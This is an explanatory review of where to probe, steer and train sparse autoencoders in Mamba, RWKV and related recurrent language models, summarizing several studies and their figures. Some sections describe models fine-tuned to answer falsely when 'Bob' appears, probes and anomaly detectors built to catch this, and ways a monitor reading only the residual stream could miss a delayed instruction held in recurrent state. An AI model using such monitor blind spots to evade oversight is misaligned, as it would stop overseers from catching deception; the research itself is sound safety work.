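# Choosing where to probe, steer and train sparse autoencoders in recurrent and state-space language models

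## Where a recurrent language model can be read and edited

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. To do this, it computes thousands of vectors called activations. Interpretability researchers read these vectors to learn what information the model has computed so far, and change them to see how the output changes. They built most of their tools for the transformer, the design behind nearly all well-known language models. In a transformer, an operation called attention gives each token access to every earlier one. A recurrent language model instead keeps a fixed-size memory, which it updates with each token, and has almost no other record of earlier tokens. State-space models are one family of recurrent models, and Gu and Dao (2023) introduced the best-known one, Mamba. RWKV, another recurrent model, comes from a separate line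 of work.

If a steering vector, a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, has less effect on Mamba than on a transformer, the technique may work less well on Mamba or it may have been applied in the wrong place. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) found a small difference of this kind when they steered a Mamba model of 2.8 billion parameters and BTLM-3B, a transformer trained on the same text collection. The largest shift they got in the probability of a targeted behaviour was 0.15 on Mamba and 0.2 on BTLM. They edited the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds its output to. Transformers and Mamba both have one, so it is the obvious place to try a transformer technique on Mamba. But Mamba also has a memory, and several vectors on the way into and out of it,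 and the gap of 0.05 doesn't show whether editing one of these instead would have worked better.

### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text or the answer from an activation. Most probes are linear. They multiply the activation by a learned weight vector, add a constant, and take the sign as a yes or a no. Training a probe doesn't change the model. For example, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba to answer falsely whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then tested whether probes trained on "Alice" prompts could still recover the true answer from the residual stream. A successful probe shows that the information is present in that vector, though the model may not use it. Failure is weaker evidence, because the information may be in another vector, or in this one in a form that a linear classifier misses.

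A steering vector is an edit. The usual recipe, contrastive activation addition, takes pairs of prompts that give opposite answers to the same question, one showing the wanted behaviour and one its opposite, and subtracts the average activations:

v = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it)

At run time the researcher multiplies v by a number, usually between −3 and 3, and adds the result to the model's activations. The subtraction that produces v doesn't require a residual vector. Paulo and colleagues used the same formula to compute one v from the residual stream and another from the memory.

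A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates an activation a as a sum of a few learned features. Its encoder computes f = ReLU(W a + b), a long list of non-negative numbers, most of which should be zero. Its decoder multiplies each number by a learned direction and adds the products. Training penalises reconstruction error and having many features active at once. When this goes well, single features respond to recognisable things, such as legal prose or a programming language, and their directions can also serve as steering vectors. Training an SAE takes far more computation than training a probe or making a steering vector, because it needs activations from a very large number of tokens, all from one place in the model, and a researcher who picks the wrong place finds out only after much of that work is done.

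### One token through two kinds of layer

In a transformer, each layer receives a token as a vector on the residual stream. Attention turns a normalised copy of that vector into a query, a key and a value, compares the query with the keys of earlier tokens, and adds a weighted sum of their values to the stream. A small feed-forward network then processes the vector separately from those of other tokens and adds its result too. Only attention moves information between positions, and it reads the stored keys and values of earlier tokens, called the KV cache.

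A Mamba layer does both jobs in one block. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) names the vectors inside it. The paper's account follows, with the sizes for Mamba-2.8B.

1. Input projection: the layer multiplies the token's normalised residual vector, 2,560 numbers, by two matrices. This yields two vectors of 5,120 numbers, one bound for the memory and one for a gate.
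2. Short convolution: each of the 5,120 channels on the memory path becomes a weighted sum of its current value and its last three, followed by a nonlinear function. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes this step as a local memory that feeds the longer one.
3. State update: the layer shrinks its old recurrent state, the fixed-size memory, and adds something computed from the new token.
4. Readout: the layer takes a weighted combination of the updated state, which brings it back to 5,120 numbers.
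5. Gate: the second vector from step 1, after its own nonlinear function, multiplies the readout channel by channel.
6. Output projection: a last matrix maps the 5,120 numbers to 2,560. This is the layer output, and the layer adds it to the residual stream.

Steps 3 and 4 are the recurrence. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, write it as

s_t = A_t s_(t−1) + B_t x_t

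y_t = C_t s_t + D_t x_t

where x_t is the output of the short convolution at token t, s_t the recurrent state and y_t the readout. A_t is the decay, the factor by which the layer shrinks its old state. The term B_t x_t is the write, what this one token adds. C_t picks out what the layer reads, and D_t passes x_t straight through.

Mamba's innovation over earlier state-space models was to let the current token set these quantities. The layer computes a step size Δ_t from x_t, and the decay is exp(Δ_t A) for a learned A, negative in the usual set-up. A large Δ_t brings the decay near 0, which wipes the state and lets the new token in; a small one brings it near 1, which preserves the state and nearly ignores the token. Gu and Dao prove that in the simplest case, with one state number per channel, A = −1 and B = 1, the update becomes

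s_t = (1 − g_t) s_(t−1) + g_t x_t

with g_t between 0 and 1 and computed from the token. This is the gate of older recurrent networks, and the reason why many authors call the decay a forget gate.

Substituting the recurrence into itself shows what the state contains:

s_t = B_t x_t + A_t B_(t−1) x_(t−1) + A_t A_(t−1) B_(t−2) x_(t−2) + …

The state is the sum of all past writes, each multiplied by every decay factor applied since. With a constant decay factor of 0.99 per token, a write keeps 37 per cent of its size after 100 tokens, and with a factor of 0.9 it keeps 0.003 per cent.

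An experimenter can use the same algebra to work out how long an edit lasts. If someone adds a vector d to the state at token t and the text stays the same, the state n tokens later differs by exactly A_(t+n) … A_(t+1) d, because the layer's later inputs come from the layers below, which the edit doesn't affect. An edit to the readout y_t doesn't change this layer's state, so it can affect later tokens only through the memories of higher layers. Wang and Reid rely on this split when they trace the influence of a state on the final output, since every path out of s_t goes through y_t or s_(t+1).

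Three relatives of this layer recur in the experiments.

Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, simplified the decay for Mamba-2 to a single number per head (a group of typically 64 or 128 channels) and made the layer's state much larger. They also moved all the projections to the start of the block, so B_t and C_t now pass through the short convolution alongside x_t instead of being computed from the convolved x_t.

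An RWKV layer pairs a time-mix module, which contains the recurrence, with a channel-mix module, which has much the same role as a transformer's feed-forward network. The layer's state is a vector in version 4 and a set of matrices, one per head, in version 5.

Gated DeltaNet also keeps a matrix per head and stores values in it under keys, much as attention does. Before each write, it removes part of what the matrix already returns for the new key. Its A_t therefore erases along that key's direction as well as shrinking the whole matrix.

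Small differences in architecture change what an edit does. In the original Mamba, editing the convolution output x_t also changes the decay, the write and the readout weights at that token, because the layer computes all of them from x_t. Mamba-2 gets the step size directly from the input projection, so editing the convolved x_t changes the write but not the decay.

### The sites and their sizes

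A description of an intervention site therefore needs to give the layer, the tensor, the token position, and whether the edit happens once or at every token. "We steered layer 20" leaves out the last three. When Paulo and colleagues steered with activations, they added a vector to the residual stream at all token positions during generation. When they used the state to control what a story was about, they added a vector to it once, at the last token before the model's response. If one method had worked and the other had failed, the reason could have been the tensor, the token position, or whether the edit was repeated.

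Layers in different architectures are better compared by their fraction of total depth than by layer number. A Mamba block has about half the parameters of a transformer layer, so Mamba-2.8B has 64 layers, while Pythia-2.8B, a transformer of the same width that is often compared with it, has 32.

The table lists the candidate tensors in one layer. The sizes for Mamba-2.8B follow from the configuration file of an instruction-tuned copy on Hugging Face. The sizes for Mamba-2 2.7B follow from a Mamba-2 configuration on Hugging Face that has the same width and depth as Wang and Reid list for the 2.7B model.

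| Tensor in one layer | Mamba-2.8B | Mamba-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, per token | 2,560 | 2,560 |
| Convolution input or output, per token | 5,120 | 5,376 (x, B and C together) |
| Convolution buffer (last three inputs) | 5,120 × 3 | 5,376 × 3 |
| Decay A_t | 5,120 × 16 | 80 (one per head) |
| Write B_t x_t | 5,120 × 16 | 80 × 64 × 128 |
| Recurrent state s_t | 5,120 × 16 = 81,920 | 80 × 64 × 128 = 655,360 |
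| Readout y_t, per token | 5,120 | 80 × 64 = 5,120 |
| Gate, per token | 5,120 | 5,120 |
| Layer output, per token | 2,560 | 2,560 |

One layer's state is 32 times the size of a residual vector in Mamba-2.8B and 256 times in Mamba-2 2.7B. This is inconvenient for probes, because more inputs make it easier to fit noise, and can be prohibitive for SAEs. The decoder of an ordinary SAE with 32,768 features has 84 million weights on the residual stream, 2.7 billion on a single flattened Mamba-2.8B state (about as many as the whole model), and 21 billion on a Mamba-2 state.

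These states are small, however, compared with a transformer's memory. If each of Pythia-2.8B's 32 layers stores a key and a value of full width, every token adds 163,840 numbers to the KV cache. The 64 states of Mamba-2.8B together hold as many numbers as that cache does after 32 tokens, and those of Mamba-2 2.7B hold as many as it does after 256. Anything a Mamba model retains from a longer text has to fit in its states.

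The phrase "hidden state" means different things in different papers and code. Gu and Dao use it for the recurrent state. Paulo and colleagues use it for the residual vector when they describe how a transformer layer updates its activations. Sharma and colleagues use both senses within one section, first for the quantity that a state-space model evolves over time and a paragraph later for the embedded token. In the code of vLLM, a library for running language models, the variable `hidden_states` holds the activations passed from layer to layer, and a separate cache object holds the recurrent memory. The symbols vary too. In *Mamba*, h is the recurrent state, but in the factual-recall work it is the residual vector. Wang and Reid use s for the recurrent state, while Sharma and colleagues use it for the readout. The shape usually shows which meaning applies. In Mamba-2.8B, 2,560 numbers for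 every token are the residual stream or a layer output, and 5,120 × 16 numbers that are not stored separately for each token are the recurrent state.

### Two complete cuts

Only a minority of sites intercept everything that passes from one part of the computation to another. The computation can be drawn as a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Each cell receives its token's residual vector from the row below and the same layer's memory after the previous token from the column to its left. A set of activations is a complete cut if any two runs with the same values for those activations must also have the same values for everything beyond them.

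A horizontal cut runs between two layers, say 20 and 21, across the whole text. Layer 21 starts with an empty memory and receives one residual vector per token from below. These vectors determine its writes, states and outputs, and therefore the vectors that layer 22 receives, and the same reasoning applies up to the last layer. The residual streams of all positions at one layer boundary therefore separate the lower layers from the higher ones, in Mamba as in a transformer. For T tokens, the cut contains T × 2,560 numbers, but it covers only those tokens. When the model generates another one, layers 1 to 20 process it with their own unedited memories, so an experimenter who wants an edit at the cut to persist has to repeat it at the new position.

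A vertical cut separates the model's computation through token t from its computation from token t + 1 onward. To process token t + 1, each layer combines the input from below with its own recurrent state and the last three inputs to its short convolution. It uses nothing else from the past, including earlier residual vectors. The recurrent states and convolution buffers of all layers therefore contain all the past information that can affect later computation. For Mamba-2.8B, that is 6.2 million numbers, however long the text. In a transformer, the KV cache plays this role and grows with every token. For a hybrid model, which mixes recurrent and attention layers, the cut must include both kinds of memory. Wang and Reid describe their combined readout of Nemotron-3.5, an NVIDIA hybrid, as incomplete because it covers the residual stream and the recurrent states but omits the KV cache.

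The convolution buffers hold only three tokens per layer, but in some tasks they can carry nearly all the information the model needs. In *Achilles' Heel of Mamba*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small Mamba models on number sequences where a pair of "anchor" tokens determines which function to apply to the number before them. When they cut every route through the recurrent state from those three tokens to later ones, the outputs hardly changed. When they instead replaced the later tokens' activations just after the convolution with those from a sequence that had different anchors, nearly all outputs switched to the other sequence's answer. The task is artificial, and language models surely rely on their states more than this. But the convolution's reach grows by three tokens with each layer, so in a 64-layer model it could in principle extend to 192 tokens. Swapping all the recurrent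 states but not the buffers can therefore still let information from the original sequence through.

A single position's residual vector is not a complete cut. Compare the prompts "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". Before the first layer, the vectors at the final "of" are identical, but the correct continuations differ, so the difference must reach the upper layers through other positions. Sharma and colleagues tested this layer by layer with activation patching, using pairs of prompts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played" and "Pelé professionally played". They copied one activation at a time from the Jordan run into the Pelé run and measured how much of the probability of "basketball" this restored. Across 400 facts, restoring the residual vector at the last token of the prompt had a negligible effect up to about layer 46 of 64 and a nearly complete effect after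 that. If one position's vector were a complete cut, restoring it would have recovered the answer at every layer. In the early and middle layers, the last token of the subject's name was the position that mattered.

A single layer's state is not enough, for a similar reason. If you replace the state of layer 20 after token t, the other 63 layers continue from their own states, and the change doesn't affect the layers below 20 until the model generates a different token. Wang and Reid give some evidence that the states of different layers hold different information. They gave Mamba-1 lists of 80 words and counted how many earlier words they could recover from the recurrent states with a lens, a map from an activation to scores over the vocabulary. The count was 0.3 words with a sparse selection of layers and 7.5 with 63 layers. Part of that rise comes from the counting rule, which credits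 a word if any layer reveals it, so each added layer is another chance to recover the word. Still, someone who looked only at the sparse selection would have concluded that the states retained almost nothing.

An incomplete site can still be useful for steering, because a steering vector only has to tip the output one way and need not control every path. If an edit at one position or in one layer's state does nothing, the information may simply have bypassed the edit, and the technique may be sound. Copying a complete cut from another run reproduces that run beyond the cut by construction, so success there doesn't show where the information is located. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about their late layers, where restoring the last token's vector brings back most of the original computation, so a large effect is to be expected.

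Some researchers work in the residual stream, since every one of these architectures has it and the tools need no changes. Others work in the recurrent state, reasoning that it holds what the model has kept of the text. A third group chooses by running causal tests, such as activation patching, on each component. The most recent approach is to redesign the sparse autoencoder so that its features have the form of a write to the state. Many authors combine approaches. For example, Paulo and colleagues steered through the stream and the state together, and Wang and Reid read both at once.

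## The case for keeping to the residual stream

The cheapest choice is to go on working where transformer researchers already work. Mamba, RWKV and nearly all recent transformers share one rule for updating the residual stream:

h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

Here h_l is the residual vector that enters layer l at one token position, and F_l is everything the layer computes, including whatever it takes from earlier tokens through attention or a recurrent state. These models are also pre-norm, meaning that each layer normalises its own copy of h_l rather than the stream itself. The original 2017 transformer normalised the stream after each addition, so every layer rescaled the contributions of all earlier layers. Paulo and colleagues think it is unclear whether methods that read predictions from the stream suit that older design. If their doubt is justified, a technique developed on recent transformers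 may transfer more easily to Mamba than to the original transformer.

The additive rule matters most for steering. Suppose a researcher adds αv to h_l, where v is a steering vector and α its multiplier. Later layers can add to the vector or cancel part of it, but none replaces it, so the final residual vector is

h_l + αv + (the outputs of layer l and all later layers, recomputed)

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) splits the effect on a transformer's output in the same way, into a part that persists through the additions and a remainder. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) credits the additive form with making activation steering possible. Neither argument depends on attention, but in a recurrent model the remainder includes another route. Layer l computes its write from the edited vector, so the edit also enters the recurrent state and reaches later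 tokens through it. For this reason, Paulo and colleagues expected residual steering to work on recurrent models even without direct edits to the state.

The residual stream, unlike the models' memories, also has the same size in models of similar scale. Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M both have residual vectors of 768 numbers, and the 2.8B versions have 2,560. A linear probe on either 2.8B model has 2,561 parameters, and an SAE with a given number of features takes the same amount of storage. A researcher can run the same code with the same settings on both and attribute more of the difference in results to the models.

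### Steering seven behaviours

Paulo and colleagues first tested this view in a 2024 study, which also appeared in the 2025 AAAI conference proceedings as *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* To test steering, they used a dataset that Nina Rimsky and colleagues had built for Llama 2. It contains two-way multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility, hallucination, myopic reward, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. One corrigibility question is whether the model consents to using more slang, as its developers would like.

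The comparison covered two pairs of models. Mamba-2.8B and BTLM-3B were both trained on the SlimPajama text collection and then fine-tuned on the same chat data. In the larger pair, RWKV-5 7B was fine-tuned on that chat data too, but Llama-2-7B-chat came with its own chat training. The first pair is therefore much better controlled.

For each behaviour and each layer, they computed the steering vector at the position of the answer letter. They didn't rescale the vectors to a common length, because vectors of the same length have different effects in different models. Steering had the largest effect in the middle layers of all four models. For each multiplier, they reported the layer with the largest effect, which can inflate the figures.

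The largest shifts, 0.15 for Mamba and 0.2 for BTLM, aren't directly comparable because Mamba's was on survival instinct and BTLM's was on hallucination. Mamba responded somewhat less than BTLM on a good share of the seven behaviours, and steering had little or no effect on sycophancy and refusal. In the 7B pair, RWKV responded less than Llama on some behaviours, again including sycophancy and refusal, though its response was steadier. Positive and negative multipliers shifted RWKV's behaviour in consistent directions across layers, while Llama's response could rise and then fall as the multiplier grew. I suspect that steadiness would be more useful than a slightly larger maximum to someone who has to fix a multiplier in advance.

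### Predictions at intermediate layers

A lens needs even less from the architecture than steering does. The simplest one, the logit lens, treats a middle layer as if it were the last. It applies the model's final normalisation and its unembedding matrix W_U, which turns a vector into scores over the vocabulary:

LogitLens(h_l) = LayerNorm(h_l) W_U

This often gives poor results in early layers, because the later ones would have moved the vector a long way. The tuned lens corrects for that movement with a learned matrix and offset for each layer:

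TunedLens_l(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l h_l + b_l)

Training adjusts A_l and b_l until the resulting distribution is close to the model's final prediction. The procedure uses only the residual vector and the final output, so it works the same way whether or not F_l contains attention.

Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for three sizes of Mamba, from 790 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and for a 3B version of RWKV-4. They used text from the Pile, the dataset used to train all of these models and the Pythia transformers. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a distribution gives more probability to the actual next token. At every layer the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth, as it does in transformers.

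In the early layers, Mamba's logit lens did much worse than RWKV's, but by the later layers the two had similar perplexities. The reported cause of the early gap is that these Mamba models have tied embeddings, meaning that one matrix both turns tokens into vectors and turns vectors into scores. In early layers, the residual vector is still close to the current token's embedding, so multiplying it by that matrix gives the highest score to the token the model has just read. Transformers with tied embeddings are open to the same distortion, but someone who compared only early layers could easily mistake it for a property of recurrent models.

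The tuned lens also had higher perplexity on Mamba than on the other models at the same fraction of depth, at every size. Paulo and colleagues again suspect the tied embeddings. This explanation is less certain here, because a trained A_l can learn to move the vector away from the current token. A comparison with an untied Mamba of the same size would help settle the question.

### Probes on models that answer falsely

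The experiment with "Alice" and "Bob" comes closest to a safety application. It reproduces earlier work by Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose on transformers. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba-2.8B and BTLM-3B separately on each of eleven true-or-false tasks, ranging from sentiment and science questions to arithmetic. Each fine-tuned model learned to answer truthfully for Alice and falsely for Bob.

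The probes were trained on easy questions in Alice's prompts and tested on hard questions in Bob's, so they had to generalize across two changes at once. The easy questions represent cases where people can check the answer, and the hard ones represent cases where they can't. The score is AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

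Paulo and colleagues name seven linear methods and report results for six in a table. Logistic regression, difference in means and linear discriminant analysis are three ways of fitting a direction to labelled examples. A fourth method applies logistic regression to contrast pairs, which show the same question with opposite answers. The other two, contrast-consistent search (CCS) and contrastive representation clustering (CRC), look for a direction in such pairs without labels. The table gives averages over the eleven tasks, and its last two columns are for an anomaly detector built from the same probes.

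| Method | Mamba, probe | BTLM, probe | Mamba, anomaly | BTLM, anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| CCS | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| CRC | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

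Two of these figures differ from the paper's summary. The summary lists 0.52 for BTLM's contrast-pair probe, but the eleven task scores average 0.71. This looks like a copying error, since 0.52 is the score on the last task. The summary also lists 0.82 for Mamba's anomaly detector with discriminant analysis, but the task scores average 0.79. The first discrepancy matters more because it makes it look as if one of the standard methods failed on the transformer.

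Mamba scores higher than BTLM with every probe, but the gap is too small to show that Mamba's stream is easier to read. Nearly half of its lead with logistic regression comes from one task, multiplication, where Mamba scores 0.83 and BTLM 0.48. With the difference-in-means probe, the scores on that task are 0.87 and 0.85, so BTLM's stream contained the answer but logistic regression failed to find it.

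The failures are as informative as the averages because they are similar in both models. On modular addition and squaring, the probes average about 0.5 in both. The models may have had little knowledge of modular addition for the probes to find, since their own answers to hard questions in Alice's prompts scored only 0.59. On squaring, the models' answers scored 0.77 and 0.76, so both had some knowledge that the probes didn't recover. CCS also failed in the same way in both models, with its average falling to 0.54 when it was trained on all the contexts, including Bob's.

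The anomaly detector is meant to flag unusual contexts without identifying what is wrong. It collects a probe's outputs from all layers, fits a Gaussian distribution to the easy Alice examples and measures how far a new example lies from them. Mamba did slightly worse at this with every method, and some gaps on single tasks were large. With logistic regression, the detector for natural-language inference scored 0.60 on Mamba and 1.00 on BTLM. Part of the reason may be that Mamba has more layers, each of which adds a dimension to the Gaussian that must be fitted.

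### Matching sparse autoencoder features

SAEs allow a broader comparison than steering and probing, which look for directions that the researcher has chosen in advance. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on the residual stream after every layer of Pythia-160M, a transformer, and Mamba-130M. This gave 12 SAEs for Pythia and 24 for Mamba, each with 24,576 features. They then ran both models on the same million tokens of text. For each Pythia feature, they searched all layers of Mamba for the feature whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

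The average of these best correlations was 0.681. A search through some 590,000 candidates will find a fairly good match for almost anything, so Wang and colleagues repeated the search on random SAEs with the same number of features and the same sparsity. The average for the random SAEs had less than a 1 per cent chance of exceeding 0.196. Matching individual neurons instead of SAE features gave 0.291, against a random baseline of 0.078.

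As upper references, matching Pythia with a second Pythia trained from a different random seed gave 0.725, and matching two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia gave 0.806. SAE training alone therefore accounts for much of the distance from a perfect score. Training a new transformer lowers the score by another 0.081, and switching to Mamba lowers it by a further 0.044.

| Setting | Pythia to Mamba | Pythia to second Pythia | Same Pythia, new SAEs |
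|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, general web text | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| Small models, code | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| Small models, top-k SAEs | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |
| 2.8B models | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 |

The top-k SAEs in the third row keep a fixed number of the most active features for each token. All the scores are higher in the 2.8B models, but the drop from switching to Mamba is no smaller. It is 0.055, more than the 0.031 that separates the two Pythias from the limit set by SAE training. The first version of the paper by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) used a different text collection and reported 0.74, 0.76 and 0.81.

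A high average could also come from simple features. Pairs with correlations near 1 are mostly features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Every language model that starts from token embeddings has that information in its stream, whatever its layers do. More abstract features tend to score between 0.3 and 0.8, even when both members of a pair have the same theme, because each responds more strongly to different examples. To account for this, Wang and colleagues subtract each feature's score in the second Pythia from its score in Mamba. More than 60 per cent of the differences are smaller than 0.05, and 90 per cent lie between −0.23 and 0.07. I find this the most persuasive result in the paper, because a feature's simplicity raises both scores and subtracting one from the other largely removes that effect.

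The matched features are also at similar relative depths. For example, a feature from layer 4 of Pythia's 12 layers most often matches one near layer 8 of Mamba's 24.

RWKV fits the pattern less well. The matches for Pythia's features in RWKV-169M averaged 0.61, and the matches for RWKV's features in Pythia averaged only 0.49. The corresponding figures for Mamba are 0.68 and 0.74. Without a second RWKV model as a control, it is hard to tell whether the lower averages are due to the recurrence, the model's training or the quality of its SAEs.

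In a later study, *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) describe 99.98 per cent of Mamba-130M's features as aligned with a feature of Pythia-70M, but their evidence is weaker. Using 10 million tokens, they scored each pair of features by dividing the number of tokens on which both were active by the number on which either was active. They counted scores above 0.35 as aligned, and the highest score was 0.41. If two features are active equally often, a score of 0.35 means that each is active on only about half of the other's tokens. Two unrelated features that were each active on 55 per cent of tokens would score 0.38 by chance. Nagaraj and colleagues took their thresholds from the observed scores and acknowledge that they had no chance baseline, so the percentage adds little to the earlier result.

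### Whether the theory covers recurrent layers

These experiments show that linear methods work on the stream of a recurrent model, but they don't explain why. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) offers an explanation for transformers. It starts from four premises: layers add their outputs to the stream, the model applies the same weights at every position, its token scores are a linear function of the last residual vector, and attention passes information between tokens through linear maps.

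They call a feature f communicable if it occurs in more than one context and some linear combination of a linear map's outputs recovers its value. For the unembedding matrix, this means that there is a vector φ with

φᵀ W_U h(c) = g(f(c))

for every context c, where h(c) is the residual vector and g assigns a number to each value of f. Now set w = W_Uᵀ φ. Any two contexts with the same value of f must give the same product wᵀh(c), so their residual vectors can differ only in directions at right angles to w. The information about f therefore has the same place in every context, and a probe or a steering vector can find it there.

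The conclusion follows quickly from the premises because the definition already assumes that a linear map can recover the feature. The theorem then establishes where that map finds it. An experiment by Saurez and colleagues is more useful evidence. They trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output with a nonlinear network. The model reached about 95 per cent accuracy, while a linear probe on the same vectors reached about 20 per cent. In some training runs a linear structure appeared anyway, and the probe succeeded. So a linear readout forces the information into a linear form, which a nonlinear readout allows but does not require.

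Three of the premises hold for Mamba as they stand, but the one about attention doesn't. For given attention weights, a head multiplies the source token's value by fixed matrices and adds the result to the destination token's stream. In Mamba, a nonlinear function follows the short convolution, and the layer computes the write weights and the decay from its output, so the source token's information enters the state multiplied by quantities that depend on that same information. The gate is less of a problem because it depends on the destination token, so it is a fixed scaling for any given destination token. RWKV's time-mix module, which Paulo and colleagues describe as a form of linear attention, may come closer to meeting the premise.

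For Mamba, then, the theorem covers features that the unembedding matrix reads from the stream. It gives no guarantee for information that a layer reads from the stream and writes to its state, because the layer reads it nonlinearly, as in the modular-division experiment. Saurez and colleagues name nonlinear gating as a limit of their result, which they tested only on transformers.

### Whether the stream is enough for a monitor

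The obvious objection is that all these experiments examine the residual stream, which both architectures share. Both kinds of model add to this stream, predict the next token from it and learn from similar text, so we should expect their streams to have something in common. An SAE on the stream doesn't decompose what a layer holds in its recurrent state, and a successful steering vector doesn't show that the state works like a KV cache. Weak results, such as those on sycophancy and refusal, are also ambiguous. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a study of RWKV-6 and the hybrid Zamba2, an effect seemed weak because the search of sites was incomplete.

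Monitoring a model may not require understanding its recurrent state. A monitor has to flag what the model is doing, and the model's next token depends only on the last layer's residual vector at the current position. Anything in the recurrent state that influences that token has to enter the stream first. The probes on Bob's prompts, for example, recovered the true answer well above chance, although the experimenters knew nothing about how the state had carried the name "Bob" forward.

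This answer is sound for a monitor that checks each token as the model produces it, if the monitor reads from a late enough layer, because a probe at a middle layer can miss information that a later layer retrieves from its own state. The answer is weaker for a monitor meant to warn in advance. A model might read an instruction early in a long document and act on it a thousand tokens later. In between, the instruction may not affect the model's predictions, and the residual stream may show no trace of it even though the states still hold it.

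The age of the evidence also limits how far we can rely on it. The steering, lens and false-answer experiments date from 2024 and used the original Mamba and versions 4 and 5 of RWKV. The largest recurrent model in those experiments had 7 billion parameters and was used only in the steering tests. The 2025 SAE comparison used models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and in 2026 Nagaraj and colleagues worked with only 130 million. Since larger models have the same additive stream, the methods should at least run on them unchanged. Only experiments can show whether they would work as well. The 2.8B SAE results are unclear on this, because scores were higher throughout but the gap between architectures was no smaller.

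## The case for the recurrent state

The clearest reason to look in the recurrent state is that a model may read an instruction early and act on it much later. While the model processes the text in between, the state can hold content that the current residual vector lacks, and someone who probes or steers only the residual stream will miss it.

### Earlier work on LSTMs

Researchers were reading and editing recurrent memories before transformers became dominant. The usual recurrent network at the time was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which carries two vectors from token to token. The cell vector c_t is the memory, and the hidden vector h_t is the layer's output:

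c_t = f_t c_(t−1) + i_t u_t

h_t = o_t tanh(c_t)

All products are elementwise. The forget gate f_t is the decay, and the write is i_t u_t, the input gate i_t times a candidate value u_t. The output gate o_t sets how much of the cell vector the layer passes on. The network computes all three gates, each between 0 and 1, from the current input and the previous hidden vector.

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied how an LSTM with two layers of 650 units represents grammatical number. An English verb must agree with its subject, so in "the boy near the cars greets the guy" a model has to keep track of the singular subject across a plural noun. They trained probes on five vectors in each layer (hidden, cell and the three gates) to predict whether the main verb was singular or plural. On sentences where the LSTM preferred the right verb form, probes on the second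 layer's cell vector averaged 91 per cent accuracy and those on its hidden vector averaged 90 per cent. Where the LSTM preferred the wrong form, these averages fell to 65 and 62 per cent.

A probe trained on one word between the subject and the verb usually worked on the other words between them, but probes trained on the subject or the verb transferred poorly. The LSTM seems to represent grammatical number one way when it reads the noun and another way when it carries that information forward. A steering direction computed at one token may therefore not work a few tokens later.

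Giulianelli and colleagues then used the probes to edit the LSTM's state. They paused the LSTM after the subject, measured how far each probe's prediction was from the correct number, and moved the hidden and cell vectors of both layers a small step in the direction that reduced the error. The model processed the rest of the sentence without further edits. Accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent on 41 natural sentences, a gain of about three sentences, and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent on 369 nonsense sentences with the same grammar, a gain of about 18. The second result is more reliable because the sample is larger. Since the experimenters supplied the correct answer, the result shows that the LSTM uses this information, and that a single edit to its memory can still affect a verb several words later.

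Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) later studied the same LSTM in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, setting each of its 1,300 units to zero in turn. Two units in the second layer mattered far more than the rest. Zeroing unit 988 reduced accuracy on a singular subject followed by a plural noun from 87.2 to 54.2 per cent, and zeroing unit 776 reduced accuracy on a plural subject followed by a singular noun from 92.0 to 48.0 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

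In each of these two units, the input gate opens at the subject to store its number. The forget gate then stays near 1 and the input gate near 0 until the verb, so the unit keeps the number through the words in between. A third unit, active between subject and verb, has unusually strong connections that raise their forget gates and lower their input gates. Other units also encode number, but the next noun overwrites it. When Lakretz and colleagues excluded the two units, a classifier trained at the subject on the remaining units made systematically wrong predictions by the second noun.

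These studies make the memory a natural place to look, but they can't settle the choice between stream and state because this LSTM has no residual stream. The probes also did about equally well on the cell and hidden vectors, so they found little in the memory that they couldn't find in the layer's output. Unlike in Mamba, an LSTM's hidden vector feeds back into its gates, so an edit can change what the layer later keeps and writes. Giulianelli and colleagues saw their edit's effect spread to the gates and sometimes grow. An edit to a Mamba state can only fade at the rate set by the decay, at least until it changes the generated text.

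### Steering through the state

Paulo and colleagues brought this kind of edit to modern recurrent models under the name state steering. For a behaviour z and layer l, the steering vector is

v_l = E[s_l | z] − E[s_l | not z]

where s_l is the layer's recurrent state and E denotes an average over prompts. It is the residual recipe with one tensor exchanged for another. They used the same multiple-choice questions on seven behaviours as in their residual experiments, and state steering changed the answers of both Mamba and RWKV-5.

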